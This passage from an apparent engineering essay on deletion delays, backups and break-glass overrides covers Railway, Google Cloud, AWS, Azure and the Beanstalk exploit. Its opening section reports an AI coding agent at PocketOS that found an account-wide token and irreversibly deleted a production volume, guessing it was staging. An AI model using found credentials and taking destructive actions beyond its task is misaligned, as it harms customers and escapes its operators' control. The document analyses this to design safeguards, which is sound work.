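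When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation. The explanation is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted.

A customer who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the decision. Through the API, the deletion ran immediately "with no way to undo it", according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident. Eleven days earlier, a Railway employee had told antjanlaban, who lost a volume in the same way, that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The API documentation warned that deletion was permanent, but a separate page described the 48-hour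 window, and a customer who read only that page could easily have expected the window to apply to API deletions too.

The deletion also cascaded to other things that belonged to the volume. The backups disappeared from the website, and Crane believed they were gone because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

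Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on the social network X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway recovered it on Sunday, within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact. Abdelwahab explains that the backups had only looked unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up any.

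Crane noticed the deletion almost at once, and the repair took half an hour. Reaching someone who could use Railway's copy seems to have taken most of the two days in between. If the API had delayed the deletion by even a few hours, Crane could have cancelled it without anyone's help.

Customers can't count on a provider's private copy. When antjanlaban also asked whether Railway had its own snapshot, the employee offered none. Crane's post, by contrast, had drawn more than 6.8 million views by the following Wednesday.

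Crane and Railway disagreed about whether tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but the process for creating tokens didn't make this option obvious, and the token in this incident covered the whole account. A narrower token might not have protected the data, because those limits restrict only where a token works, and a token for managing production domains would still have needed access to production.

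Critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds AI agent deletes company database*. The distinction matters little in practice, because any program that can read a file can use a token stored in it.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to volume deletions by either route and also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the issue "can't happen moving forward", which is true of the delete command. But muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported accidentally replacing a database volume on 7 May, after the change. A reply on Railway's forum said that customers can recover a deleted volume within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if this customer had wiped the volume instead.

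### Containers and their contents

Deleting a container usually deletes its contents, sometimes before the container itself is gone. Google Cloud, for example, deletes a project's files before the project, and warns that Pub/Sub, its messaging service, may also delete data early.

A customer who deletes a whole Google Cloud project containing Oracle databases gets a recovery period, but one who deletes the databases directly loses them permanently, according to Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources*. Charges for the databases continue during the recovery period, and Google Cloud mentions deleting them first as a way to stop the charges. This gives customers a financial reason to choose the irreversible deletion. Google Cloud protects the project, whose deletion already has a delay, with a lien, a lock that someone must remove before shutting the project down.

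AWS is more careful with encryption keys that have copies in several regions. The waiting period for the primary copy starts only after all the replicas have been deleted. The replicas and the primary each have a minimum wait of seven days, so destroying the whole set takes at least 14 days.

### Destroying the key

A file with a 90-day deletion window can become unreadable after a week if someone deletes its encryption key and the key's waiting period is only seven days. The company should make the key's waiting period at least as long as the longest window on any data the key protects. AWS limits the waiting period for keys to 30 days, so giving files a longer window doesn't protect them from the deletion of their key.

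Some customers create the secret part of a key themselves and import it into AWS. They can delete this key material separately, with no waiting period, and the key then stops working almost at once. AWS's *Delete imported key material* describes this as a quick, temporary way to stop a key's use, and it works well when an intruder is using the key. But the key works again only if the customer imports the same material again, as AWS's *DeleteImportedKeyMaterial* explains. A customer who has lost the original material permanently loses the encrypted data.

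A customer who imports key material should keep the original somewhere that the key's administrators can't delete it, and practise reimporting it. Deleting the material doesn't change the status of a key that is already pending deletion, so an administrator who cancels a key's deletion should also check that its material is still there.

AWS also lets customers use a key kept in a system outside AWS. Deleting the AWS entry for that key doesn't affect the key itself, and AWS's waiting period doesn't apply when someone deletes the key in the outside system. The customer has to set up a delay there too.

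### Overwriting and emptying

A program can destroy data without deleting the object that holds it. Ransomware does this by replacing files with encrypted versions. Google's storage service guards against it by keeping the old version of an overwritten file for the soft-deletion period.

A database is harder to protect this way because it constantly changes the contents of its own files. In *Volume data loss*, a Railway forum thread, a customer's tables were empty, but the volume was healthy and still held about a gigabyte. Railway's support bot replied that something had happened in the database, not the storage. The 48-hour window never started because nobody had deleted the volume.

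Point-in-time recovery covers this gap by recording every change to a database, so that engineers can rebuild the database as it was a minute before the mistake. On Railway, they can go back about four weeks, according to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*. The customer has to turn the feature on in advance, because recording starts only then. Railway builds the recovered database beside the original, so engineers can compare the two before switching.

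Restoring a backup can also destroy data. When a customer restores one of Railway's volume backups, Railway removes all the newer ones. It keeps the replaced volume, but someone who picks too old a backup in a hurry can't then try a newer one. Copying the newer backups elsewhere before restoring avoids this.

Revision history lets users return a document to an earlier version. Google found it useful for some kinds of corruption but not for most accidental deletions. When a user deletes a document, some systems also remove its earlier versions, so the user can't undo the deletion. Google recommends applying soft deletion to the history as well.

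### Changed settings and expiry dates

Reducing the soft-deletion period on a Google storage bucket affects only files deleted afterwards. Changing an automatic expiry rule can be more dangerous. If an administrator cuts the age limit for backups from 90 days to seven, the rule may delete every backup older than a week the next time it runs.

Expiry also deletes data without anyone requesting it that day. For example, AWS customers can set an expiry date on imported key material, and AWS deletes the material on that date. A system that warns people only when someone requests a deletion would miss this. Owners need notice while they can still change the date, and anyone setting an expiry rule should first see a list of what it will delete.

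### Closed accounts

An employee who closes a billing account may not know what depends on it. In *Billing restored but Compute Engine resources missing*, Odunsi reported that a company's virtual servers had disappeared. A reply on Google's forum explained that closing a billing account stops all the paid services that use it. Google may then delete some resources within the 30-day period, and the customer may not fully recover them.

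Closing an AWS account makes its encryption keys inaccessible. Google Cloud's *User data deletion* describes a recovery period of "up to 30 days, depending on past account activity" for a closed Google Account, so the customer can't assume a fixed minimum. A company should require a technical administrator to approve any account closure, and should first copy any data it needs to another account. It should also give the provider more than one contact, so that reminders about an unpaid bill reach more than one person.

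### UniSuper and deletion by the provider

In May 2024, Google deleted a large part of the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, without being asked. CyberInsider's *Google Cloud shares details on incident impacting 620000 people* reports that the fund's members couldn't use their accounts for over a week.

The cause dated from early 2023, when Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a "private cloud" for UniSuper and left one field blank. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the system filled the blank with a fixed term of one year and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. Google would have notified UniSuper before a customer-requested deletion, but it sent no notice of this one because UniSuper hadn't requested it.

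UniSuper had systems in two geographies to protect it from such a loss, but the deletion removed both, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google Cloud accidentally deleted UniSuper's private cloud subscription*. Google says the deletion affected only one of UniSuper's several private clouds, which was spread across two zones in a single region. In both accounts, the duplicates didn't help because one deletion removed them all. UniSuper's backups in Google's storage service survived, and the two companies used them, along with another company's backup software, to rebuild the systems over several days.

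The deletion came a year after the field was left blank, but the delay didn't help because nobody knew about the deadline. Google stopped using the internal tool in late 2023, but the date it had set remained in force, because retiring a dangerous tool doesn't cancel what people have already scheduled with it. After the incident, Google searched its database and checked every private cloud by hand to find others at risk.

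### Putting the delay in the storage layer

Railway delayed only deletions made on its website, and Google gave notice only of deletions that customers requested. Both left other ways of deleting data unprotected. A safer design puts the delay in the storage layer, the software that stores and erases data for every interface. If that software erases nothing until the wait is over, the delay also applies to any interface added later.

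The reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* explains that deletions on Railway's website had a grace period, but the programming interface used an operation without one. Railway's developers therefore had to add the delay to that operation separately.

New code inside a company can also delete data without the delay. Google's worst sudden losses came from developers who didn't know the existing deletion code, so it recommends interfaces that make it hard for such developers to circumvent soft deletion. One way is to use a storage service with soft deletion built in, but developers must turn the feature on.

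Google recommends three layers of protection, each for a different kind of mistake. A trash folder lets users recover data they deleted themselves. Soft deletion in the application mainly protects against developers' errors, but also helps users who have emptied the trash. Beneath the application, a storage service can use "lazy deletion", in which the application loses access at once but the service keeps the data for up to a few weeks. If a new clean-up program bypasses soft deletion and erases a million messages from the application, the storage service can still restore them.

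Google considers a long period of lazy deletion impractical for services that promise to destroy data quickly. Lazy deletion also misses some losses, because the storage layer handles emptying a database table like any other change to a file.

Some program still has to erase the data when the wait ends. Ideally, only one program has permission to do this, and it reads the deletion time from the storage system's records. If it relied on a date in the request, a faulty program could bypass the delay by sending the wrong date.

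### Delaying changes to the delay

A reduction in the window should itself take effect only after a wait. Suppose the current window is *A* days, someone asks to cut it to *B*, and the change takes effect after *W* days. The earliest permanent loss under the new setting is *W* + *B* days after the request. To give defenders as much time as before, the wait must satisfy:

*W* ≥ *A* − *B*

Cutting a 30-day window to seven days should take at least 23 days to take effect, and turning it off should take 30. An increase can take effect immediately. The wait helps only if the owner knows about the request, so the system should notify someone other than the person who made it.

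A customer with a good reason for a shorter window keeps paying for the longer one until the reduction takes effect. The rule also does not help someone who deletes a file by mistake months after a legitimate reduction. Fixing the window permanently when the customer creates the resource, as Azure and Google do for keys, is simpler, but a customer who chose badly cannot correct it.

The people who control the software can remove the delay altogether, as those in charge of the blockchain trading service Drift did.

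### Backups under separate authority

Good backups can lengthen the real delay because an intruder has to destroy them as well as the original. If the original takes *d* days to destroy and the backup takes *b*, the loss becomes permanent only after the longer of the two:

max(*d*, *b*)

A program that can empty a database immediately but needs 30 days to destroy its backups has a real delay of 30 days, unless the backups expire sooner. If one token can delete both at once, as appeared to happen at PocketOS, the backups add no delay.

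A backup needs to be stored where a cascading delete can't remove it. NetApp Volumes, a storage service on Google Cloud, keeps backups in separate "vaults", and a customer who loses a volume can restore its backups to a new one, according to Google Cloud's *About backups*. But separate storage isn't enough if the same administrator can delete both the volume and the vault. Backups are safer in another account with different administrators, who can restore data but have no access to the production system.

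Railway's guide to backups states that volume backups are lost when the volume is deleted. It recommends that customers also export the database on a schedule and store the exports elsewhere. However, the guide's example creates the storage bucket in the same project as the database. Customers who want a copy that survives the loss of the project should use the guide's other suggestion, a store outside Railway.

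The guide also suggests that the export program delete old copies. A program with that permission could delete all of them, so it is better to let it only add copies and have the backup store expire the old ones. At Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month, keeping 30 daily exports of 10 gigabytes each costs $4.50 a month.

### Listing operations by effect

Searching a list of permissions for the word "delete" would miss wiping a volume, restoring an old backup and closing an account. A company can find more of these operations by picking a loss it fears, such as never being able to read its customer database again, and asking everyone who runs the system what could cause it. The table shows part of the resulting inventory for an invented company that believes it has a 30-day window.

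| Operation | Who can do it | Real delay | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the database | Administrators | 30 days | None needed |
| Destroy its encryption key | Security staff | 7 days | Require a 30-day wait |
| Delete imported key material | Security staff | None if the original is lost | Keep the original under separate authority |
| Empty its tables | Developers and an AI agent | None | Turn on point-in-time recovery |
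| Close the billing account | Finance staff | Unknown | Require a second approval and keep an outside copy |

The 30-day delay applies to the administrators but not to the developers or the AI agent. The company should deal with the tables first, because more people can empty them and so could a routine programming error. It should also treat "unknown" as zero until the provider gives a definite answer.

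The inventory should also include combinations of operations. Deleting old backups does no immediate harm, and neither does emptying a table that has a good backup, but doing both can leave no copy of the data. The company should review the inventory whenever it adds a feature, supplier or type of account, because each can introduce another destructive operation.

### Testing each route on disposable data

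Documentation can be incomplete or out of date, so the company should test every operation it can on data that nobody needs. The tester creates a small database with known contents, carries out one operation, then tries to recover the contents without the provider's help. The test should run in a separate account, with credentials that can't reach production.

A few minutes of deleting test volumes would have shown that Railway emailed a restore link for volumes deleted on its website but offered no way to restore those deleted through its API.

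Google warns that people don't know whether they can recover their data unless they "actually do so". Its own tests have found empty backups, restores that took too long, and restores that depended on an outside storage site that wasn't always open. Google recommends running such tests automatically and continuously, because staff tend to neglect manual ones.

Railway's guide includes a practice restore. The customer loads an export into a scratch database, compares each table's row count with production, and records how long the restore took and how old the export was. The scratch database is on the same server as the production database, which makes the exercise easy but doesn't show whether the customer could recover after losing the server. An occasional restore to another provider would test that too.

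### A copy for the routes nobody has listed

Google described the one-year default that destroyed UniSuper's private cloud as "then unknown". UniSuper couldn't have included it in an inventory, and Google's own staff didn't know about it. A test on disposable data would have found it only if someone had left the same field blank and waited a year.

A company therefore still needs a copy that doesn't depend on the same account, software or provider as the original. Replicas that update automatically don't qualify, because a mistaken deletion spreads to them, often before anyone can stop it. Google recommends using different kinds of storage because a fault in the software that runs its disks is unlikely to affect tapes.

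Google needed those tapes in February 2011, when Gmail lost a significant amount of users' data despite its replicas and internal checks. Engineers had rehearsed such a recovery many times, and they restored more than 99% of the data sooner than they had estimated, although Google says four days of disruption was perhaps too long.

An independent copy is another place someone could steal the data from, and erased records remain in it until it expires. It also lacks whatever changed after the last export. Crane's fallback copy was three months old, so restoring it left the rental companies without three months of bookings. With a daily export outside Railway, they would have lost at most about a day's worth.

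## How a break-glass override is built

A company may want a break-glass override for the few emergencies that fit neither the ordinary wait nor an expedited path. The override allows the same destructive operation without the wait, so its checks have to protect the data about as well as the wait would.

### Nine steps

The company first writes down the condition that justifies an override. Microsoft, for example, reserves emergency administrator accounts for times when nobody can use the normal ones. Without a written condition, the person in a hurry decides what counts as an emergency, and the approver has nothing to check the request against.

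The request then names one operation and one resource, by its exact identifier. If it describes the resource only as "the staging volume", nobody can check whether the volume belongs to staging, which the AI agent at PocketOS got wrong. If it covers a whole account, the requester can destroy resources that nobody discussed.

The requester signs in again with a hardware key or something else an intruder can't copy from a file. If an existing session or a stored token is enough, anyone who steals one can declare an emergency.

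Someone other than the requester checks the evidence and approves the request. Azure makes this separation possible by having a separate permission for purging, and Microsoft notes that giving it to a different, trusted role "effectively requires quorum". If one person holds both the delete and purge permissions, a single stolen login or bad judgement can destroy the data.

After approval there should still be a wait, though a shorter one. Suppose that one override in 20 is a mistake, a mistaken purge costs $500,000, and people who receive a direct alert catch 80% of mistakes within an hour. An hour's wait then saves an average of:

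0.05 × $500,000 × 0.8 = $20,000

Skipping the one-hour delay makes sense only if the emergency would still cost more than $20,000 an hour after any reversible step has reduced the harm. Without a delay, an owner who notices the error a minute later can do nothing about it.

The system alerts the owners at the start of this wait, through a channel the requester doesn't control. Without that alert, nobody looks for a mistake during the hour.

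When the wait ends, the system checks that the resource hasn't changed and that no litigation hold covers it, then carries out only the approved operation. If approval instead gives the requester general permission to purge, a mistyped name can destroy a database that nobody approved for deletion.

The power then expires automatically, whether or not anyone used it. Otherwise each emergency would leave one more person able to skip the wait. Emergency stops also need a way to end. Scroll, a rollup, let a small group pause its network indefinitely, and only a majority of its security council could have lifted the pause. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* explains that Scroll fixed this by letting a minority of the council lift the pause, and that an automatic expiry would also have worked.

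Finally, someone who took no part in the decision to use the override reviews it by a set date. Without a deadline, people tend to put off the review for other work, and the company doesn't find out whether the override was necessary or how to avoid the next one. Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-08-08* (2025) is a public example. It traces a failure to a bug in the software that proves Scroll's transactions correct, records who wrote the fix and who applied it, and states that withdrawals were late but no users' money was at risk.

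### One request as a record

In this hypothetical case, an intruder has taken over an administrator's account and used it to start restoring a deleted payroll archive. The restore takes five hours because the archive is in slow storage.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Purge one file, payroll-archive-2291, deleted on 2 March and due for purging on 16 March |
| Condition | An intruder will be able to read deleted data before the company can remove the intruder |
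| Evidence | Log of the restore command at 13:50 on 5 March; the provider's estimate that the restore will finish at 18:50 and that it can't lock the intruder out before 21:00; a successful test of a second copy in a separate account |
| Requester | Duty engineer, 14:25, with a hardware key |
| Approvers | Security manager, 14:38; an engineer from another team, 14:52 |
| Alert | Phone call to the head of payroll, 14:52; answered at 15:04 |
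| Wait | One hour from the last approval, ending at 15:52 |
| Objections | None |
| Final check | File unchanged, no litigation hold, restore still running |
| Outcome | Purged at 15:52; a test at 15:55 confirmed that nobody could restore the file |
| Expiry | Power ended at 15:52; if unused, it would have ended at 16:52 |
| Review | Due 10 March, finished 9 March: purge justified, but payroll's first phone number was out of date, which cost 12 minutes |

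The one-hour wait exposed no data, because the intruder couldn't read the file before 18:50. If the restore had taken ten minutes, the approvers would have had to either shorten the wait considerably or risk the intruder reading the file.

The request moves through these states:

ordinary wait → override requested → approved, one-hour wait → purge → review

People can cancel the override request or the deletion itself in the first three states, but can cancel neither once the purge starts. Refusing the request, objecting to it or letting it expire returns the file to the ordinary wait, with its original purge date of 16 March. Cancelling the deletion restores the file. The system must ignore objections from the account the intruder controls, or the intruder could block the override.

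### How Beanstalk's emergency vote became the way in

Beanstalk, an Ethereum project that issued a coin with a target price of one dollar, let users who deposited assets vote on changes to its software. Most proposals had to go through a full voting period. Stephens's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* describes an emergency route that let a proposal take effect immediately once it was 24 hours old and had two thirds of the votes.

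On 16 April 2022 an attacker deposited enough Beans to submit two proposals. One would give $250,000 to a Ukrainian relief address. The other would transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, but voters couldn't read what it would do because it pointed to an address that didn't yet contain any code.

The next day the attacker took out a flash loan of more than $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction or the whole transaction fails. In one transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, gained about 79% of the votes, triggered the emergency route, took the assets and repaid the loan.

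The loss came to about $182 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' statement, reports about $77 million in stolen assets other than Beans, and CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the attacker's profit at $76 million. Stephens attributes most of the gap between the loss and the profit to loan repayments, fees and poor exchange rates. The price of a Bean fell by 90%. Morris (2022) reported in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* that the developers offered the attacker $1.8 million to return 90% of the money.

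The vote count was the check that failed. The software counted assets on deposit at the moment of execution, so money deposited seconds earlier counted as much as money deposited for months. The project's leaders admitted that Beanstalk "did not use a flash loan resistant measure" of support, according to The Paypers. The emergency route was weaker in this respect than the ordinary route it replaced, which closed voting before execution and so made late deposits useless.

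People had 24 hours to object, but they saw little reason to because the proposal's purpose appeared to be a donation to Ukraine. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers thought the proposal "very strange" but didn't realise it was an attack. They were able to shut off voting and pause Beanstalk, and did both soon after the theft. They might have done so a day earlier if a rule had kept strange proposals on hold until their authors explained them.

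The wait also came before the approval rather than after. Anyone who checked the count during those 24 hours would have seen a proposal far short of two thirds. If the wait had started when the proposal reached two thirds and ended with a second count, the attacker would have needed to hold the votes for a day, which a flash loan doesn't allow because it lasts only one transaction.

Stephens recommends counting only the votes held at a fixed moment, either when voting starts or shortly before. That stops last-minute borrowing, although a rich attacker could still buy votes in advance. Requiring finished, readable code in every proposal would also help, but it wouldn't be enough. In May 2023 an attacker took over voting at Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, using a proposal that contained a hidden way to change its behaviour after the vote.

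The security company Omniscia had audited Beanstalk but said the developers added the vulnerable code afterwards, which the developers disputed. Either way, a change to an override needs a new review, because an attacker who can satisfy the override's checks doesn't have to break anything else.

Beanstalk then stopped letting votes change its software directly. According to Beanstalk's documentation, changes now need the agreement of five out of nine people, who examine each transaction by hand. In an emergency they can act without a vote. The new arrangement closes the route the attacker used, but users have to trust those nine people.

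### Conditions that software can check

Beanstalk's emergency route required no evidence of an emergency, whereas L2BEAT's highest rating for rollups, Stage 2, requires evidence that the blockchain can verify. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* says users must have at least 30 days to withdraw their money before an unwanted change takes effect. A change may be instant only if it fixes a bug that has been shown on the blockchain, and the rollup's security council may intervene only in such cases.

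Having two programs check the same transactions independently can expose a bug. If their proofs are both valid but contradict each other, at least one program must be wrong, and establishing this doesn't require trusting or persuading anyone. Polygon zkEVM, a rollup, enters an emergency mode if someone submits two different valid proofs for the same batch of transactions.

The condition also limits what the council can do next. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) explains that a Stage 2 council can only choose between the answers the programs gave, not supply its own. Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had set out the principle in earlier criteria that Optimism quotes: if the code has no bugs, no group may overrule it, even unanimously.

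The power can also vary with the part of the system it affects. *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, also by Buterin, combines three ways of checking transactions. The council could immediately change the check that relies on secure hardware, but would have to wait 30 days to change either of the others, unless one of them gave contradictory results. The hardware check can't overrule the other two while they work correctly, so instant control over it is less dangerous.

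A machine-checkable condition misses any emergency it doesn't describe. If both programs share a mistake, they give the same wrong answer. Scroll's bug in August 2025 stopped its software from producing proofs, so a test for contradictory proofs would probably not have been triggered, and the council had to use its own judgement.

Conditions that software can check belong on expedited deletion paths. A break-glass override needs the other steps too, because no program can establish, for example, that an intruder will read a payroll archive before the provider can stop them.

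### Locks with and without a way out

Cloud services differ in how firmly a customer can commit to a delay. Privileged users can bypass some locks, no one can bypass others, and one kind becomes permanent only after a trial period.

AWS's Object Lock prevents anyone from permanently deleting a stored file before a set date. The countdown normally starts when someone stores the file, so a file with a 30-day lock has one day of protection left on day 29. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* also describes a variable lock that works more like a pending-deletion window. The file stays protected while a hold is on, and the countdown starts only when someone releases the hold. AWS suggests this version for recovering from ransomware and accidental deletion.

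In governance mode, a user with a special permission can delete a locked file, or shorten or remove its lock, if the request includes an explicit instruction to bypass governance mode. A programmer has to add that instruction deliberately, but AWS's website adds it by default. An administrator with the permission may therefore override a lock by accident when deleting a file on the website.

Governance mode has no stated condition, second approver or reduced wait. A customer can add them by making sure nobody normally holds the bypass permission. After approval, a separate program carries out the single approved deletion or grants the permission for a few minutes.

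In compliance mode, not even the root user can delete the file or shorten the lock, and the only way to destroy the file early is to close the AWS account. Azure's purge protection is just as strict for keys, but it lasts at most 90 days after the deletion request, so a customer who regrets enabling it knows when the wait will end. Microsoft says most Azure services that use these keys, including its storage service, require purge protection. The customer can still recover a deleted vault during the wait, but must then recreate its access roles and event subscriptions.

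A customer who uses AWS Backup Vault Lock in compliance mode sets a grace period of at least 72 hours, during which they can change or remove the lock. After that, not even AWS can remove the lock while the vault contains backups. AWS advises customers to use the grace period to test the lock against their normal work.

The test matters because a mistake can last indefinitely. If the vault contains a backup with a retention period of "Always" when the grace period ends, the customer has to keep it and pay for it as long as the account exists. The lock's minimum and maximum retention periods apply only to new backups, so the customer should check existing ones separately.

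During the grace period, an intruder can remove the lock and then delete the backups. An intruder could also create a lock and hope that nobody notices for three days, after which the victim can't delete the backups. AWS's older Glacier service avoids the second problem because its lock lapses unless the customer confirms it within 24 hours, according to AWS's *Amazon Glacier Vault Lock*. With Backup Vault Lock, the lock becomes permanent if the customer does nothing.

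| Control | Who can end the wait early | Can the customer undo the lock? | Limit or remaining way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Lock, governance mode | Anyone with the bypass permission | Yes, with that permission | Bypass the lock |
| Object Lock, compliance mode | Nobody | No | Close the account |
| Azure purge protection | Nobody | No | Ends 7 to 90 days after deletion |
| Backup Vault Lock, compliance mode | Nobody after the grace period | Only during the grace period | Close the account |

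AWS suspends a closed account for 90 days and keeps its backups during that time, then deletes the backups even if the vault has a lock. The victim of a hostile closure therefore has 90 days to reopen the account.

### Whether to have an override at all

The best reason to allow no override is that an intruder then can't gain access to one, and a manager can't pressure an engineer into using one. This applies especially to backups, which ransomware gangs target. Lacking an override is often only a small inconvenience, since a company may go years without needing to purge a backup early.

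The best reason to keep an override is that the rules themselves may be wrong. In June 2026, thieves stole about $2 million from each of two old products built by Aztec Labs, a blockchain company, within four days. Nobody could change either product's software. The second was a Stage 2 rollup that Aztec Labs had retired in 2022 and had no control over, according to The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026). After the first theft, people knew that similar software might be vulnerable, but nobody could pause it.

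Traders Union's *Repeat $2.16 million Aztec exploit raises concerns over legacy DeFi contracts* reports that researchers at the security company SlowMist linked the second theft to the product's "escape hatch", an emergency function that let users withdraw their own money. Even a system with no administrator can have an emergency route that a thief can use.

Emergency powers have also prevented losses. *Legitimate Overrides*, a dataset on blockchain emergencies, lists 137 interventions that prevented $2.51 billion in losses, an average of about $18 million each. The total depends on estimates of what thieves would otherwise have taken, and it is much smaller than the $78.81 billion lost in the dataset's 705 attacks.

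Buterin offers a simple model for weighing the two risks. Software fails with probability *p*. A council of eight can overrule it if six agree, and each member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", meaning that they sign the wrong thing and refuse to sign the right one. If the software fails, the council can't rescue it when three or more members are broken, which has a probability of 3.81%. If six or more are broken, they can cause a failure by themselves, with a probability of 0.0023%. The chance of failure is then:

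- without a council: *p*
- with a council: 0.0381*p* + 0.000023

The council makes the system safer whenever *p* is above about 1 in 41,000. If the software has a 1% chance of failing, the council cuts the risk to 0.04%.

The result depends heavily on council members being independent, and Buterin acknowledges that they could collude or fall to the same attack. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that one attack captures the whole council, the council helps only when *p* is above about 1 in 940. A company whose approvers all use the same login system also risks having one attack compromise them all.

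The arguments on both sides look stronger when the power to stop is separate from the power to destroy. Aztec's users needed someone who could stop withdrawals, but they didn't need anyone to destroy data sooner. Buterin suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals for a week or two, while still requiring six to overrule the software. A company can similarly give up the power to purge early and keep the powers to freeze and cancel.

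That arrangement suits backups with a retention period short enough for the company to wait out. It doesn't suit a seven-year lock on personal data, which could make it impossible to meet an erasure deadline unless the company can destroy a separate key for each person. It also doesn't suit production systems where one wrong setting could leave the company paying for years. Those systems are better off with an override, provided the company can operate it safely.

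### Making sure it works in an emergency

An override may depend on the system that has just failed. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. Its staff reach its systems through its own security products, so an outage of those products can cut them off from the tools they need to fix it. Cloudflare described the problem as "Cloudflare runs on Cloudflare", in a passage quoted by sysdesign-wiki's *Dependency on self*.

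Cloudflare revised its break-glass procedures and had its engineers practise them. Automation keeps the emergency routes working, but the drills give staff "the muscle memory to use them under pressure", as Cloudflare put it (quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange*, 2026). A communications team practised alongside the engineers because, during past incidents, technical findings hadn't always reached customers as clear updates.

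Many companies have staff sign in to Microsoft's cloud through the company's own login system. If the connection between the two fails, nobody can sign in that way, so Microsoft's *Create and manage emergency access accounts* recommends keeping at least two emergency accounts in the cloud itself.

Microsoft's advice on protecting these accounts is inconsistent. Its *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends exempting at least one account from multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, in case that check fails. But a moderator on Microsoft's forum wrote in October 2024 that emergency accounts would also need it once Microsoft began enforcing it, and recommended a passkey or a certificate. A passkey on a hardware device in a safe meets the requirement and doesn't depend on a phone network or the company's login system.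 The company should keep a second device in another building.

Credentials can also expire while nobody is using them, and a company may discover this only during a crisis. Microsoft recommends testing emergency accounts every quarter and changing their credentials every 90 days, or immediately when staff leave. Any sign-in to such an account, and any change to its password or permissions, should set off a high-priority alert to other administrators.

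The system should ask for a reply to each alert, since an alert can be sent without being read, and try the next person if none comes within, say, ten minutes. If nobody replies, the request should normally return to the ordinary wait, because the reduced wait protects the data only if someone is available to object. A company can make an exception for conditions so serious that it would rather risk a mistaken purge than wait, but it should decide which ones in advance.

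The people on call need to know how quickly they must respond. Guidance that Lewellen co-wrote for OpenZeppelin suggests committing to explicit deadlines, such as pausing a system within 30 minutes of detecting a severe attack and reviewing a proposed fix within 48 hours. It also advises against having too many approvers in one legal jurisdiction, because a single authority could then restrict what they do.

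A useful drill runs the whole procedure on a disposable database and has the owner cancel the purge during the reduced wait. The team can use the results to set the length of that wait. If owners took 6, 9, 14 and 41 minutes to cancel after the alert in the past year's four drills, a 30-minute wait would have been too short in one of them. At least one drill should take place at night with the normal login system switched off, because a test at a desk on a weekday afternoon doesn't show whether anyone can get to the safe.

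## How overrides become routine

An override that works at night with the login system down also works on an ordinary weekday afternoon. If the normal wait is seven days and the override takes ten minutes, someone with a deadline will eventually use it for work that isn't an emergency. Most deletions are correct, so usually nothing goes wrong and nobody asks why the override was used.

Suppose a developer is rebuilding a test system but can't reuse a password's name because the deleted password still holds it. The developer gives the reason "urgent, blocking release" and purges the old password. A colleague with the same problem copies the request. A month later, someone adds the purge to the script that rebuilds the system every night. The manager who used to review three overrides a week now has 60, nearly all with the same reason, and stops reading them closely. A mistaken or hostile purge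 with that reason would probably go unnoticed. The developers used the override because the name was blocked, and a stricter approval form would not have freed it.

### What ordinary use does to a review

A hypothetical company makes 10,000 deletions a year, of which 100 are real emergencies. If people use the override only in emergencies, reviewers have 100 cases to read. If people also use it for 20% of the other 9,900 deletions, reviewers have 2,080 cases, and only 4.8% of them are emergencies.

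With *N* deletions, *E* emergencies and a share *r* of the rest going through the override, the genuine share is:

*E* / (*E* + *r*(*N* − *E*))

| Share of ordinary deletions using the override | Cases to review | Genuine emergencies among them | Review time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100% | 17 hours |
| 1% | 199 | 50% | 33 hours |
| 5% | 595 | 17% | 99 hours |
| 20% | 2,080 | 4.8% | 347 hours |
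| 50% | 5,050 | 2% | 842 hours |

Emergencies are rare, so a little ordinary use of the override is enough to outnumber them. In the second row, only 2% of all deletions use the override, but half of those are already non-emergencies.

Reviewers who can't read every override may read a random sample. Suppose five of the year's overrides are hostile and a reviewer reads 100. The reviewer has a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the five if there were 199 overrides that year, but only a 22% chance if there were 2,080.

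People who approve overrides beforehand face the same high volume of requests, with less time for each one. An approver who has seen 20 harmless requests for every real emergency will expect the next one to be harmless too.

### Exceptions in hospital records

Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where an override opens a patient's record to someone who wouldn't normally have access. Opening a record destroys nothing, and delay can harm the patient. Hystad (2014) points out in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* that most safety-critical systems refuse access in case of doubt, while hospitals allow it. Hospital override rates are therefore a poor guide to what to expect in a deletion system, but it is easier to compare how overrides spread and how that spread affects reviews.

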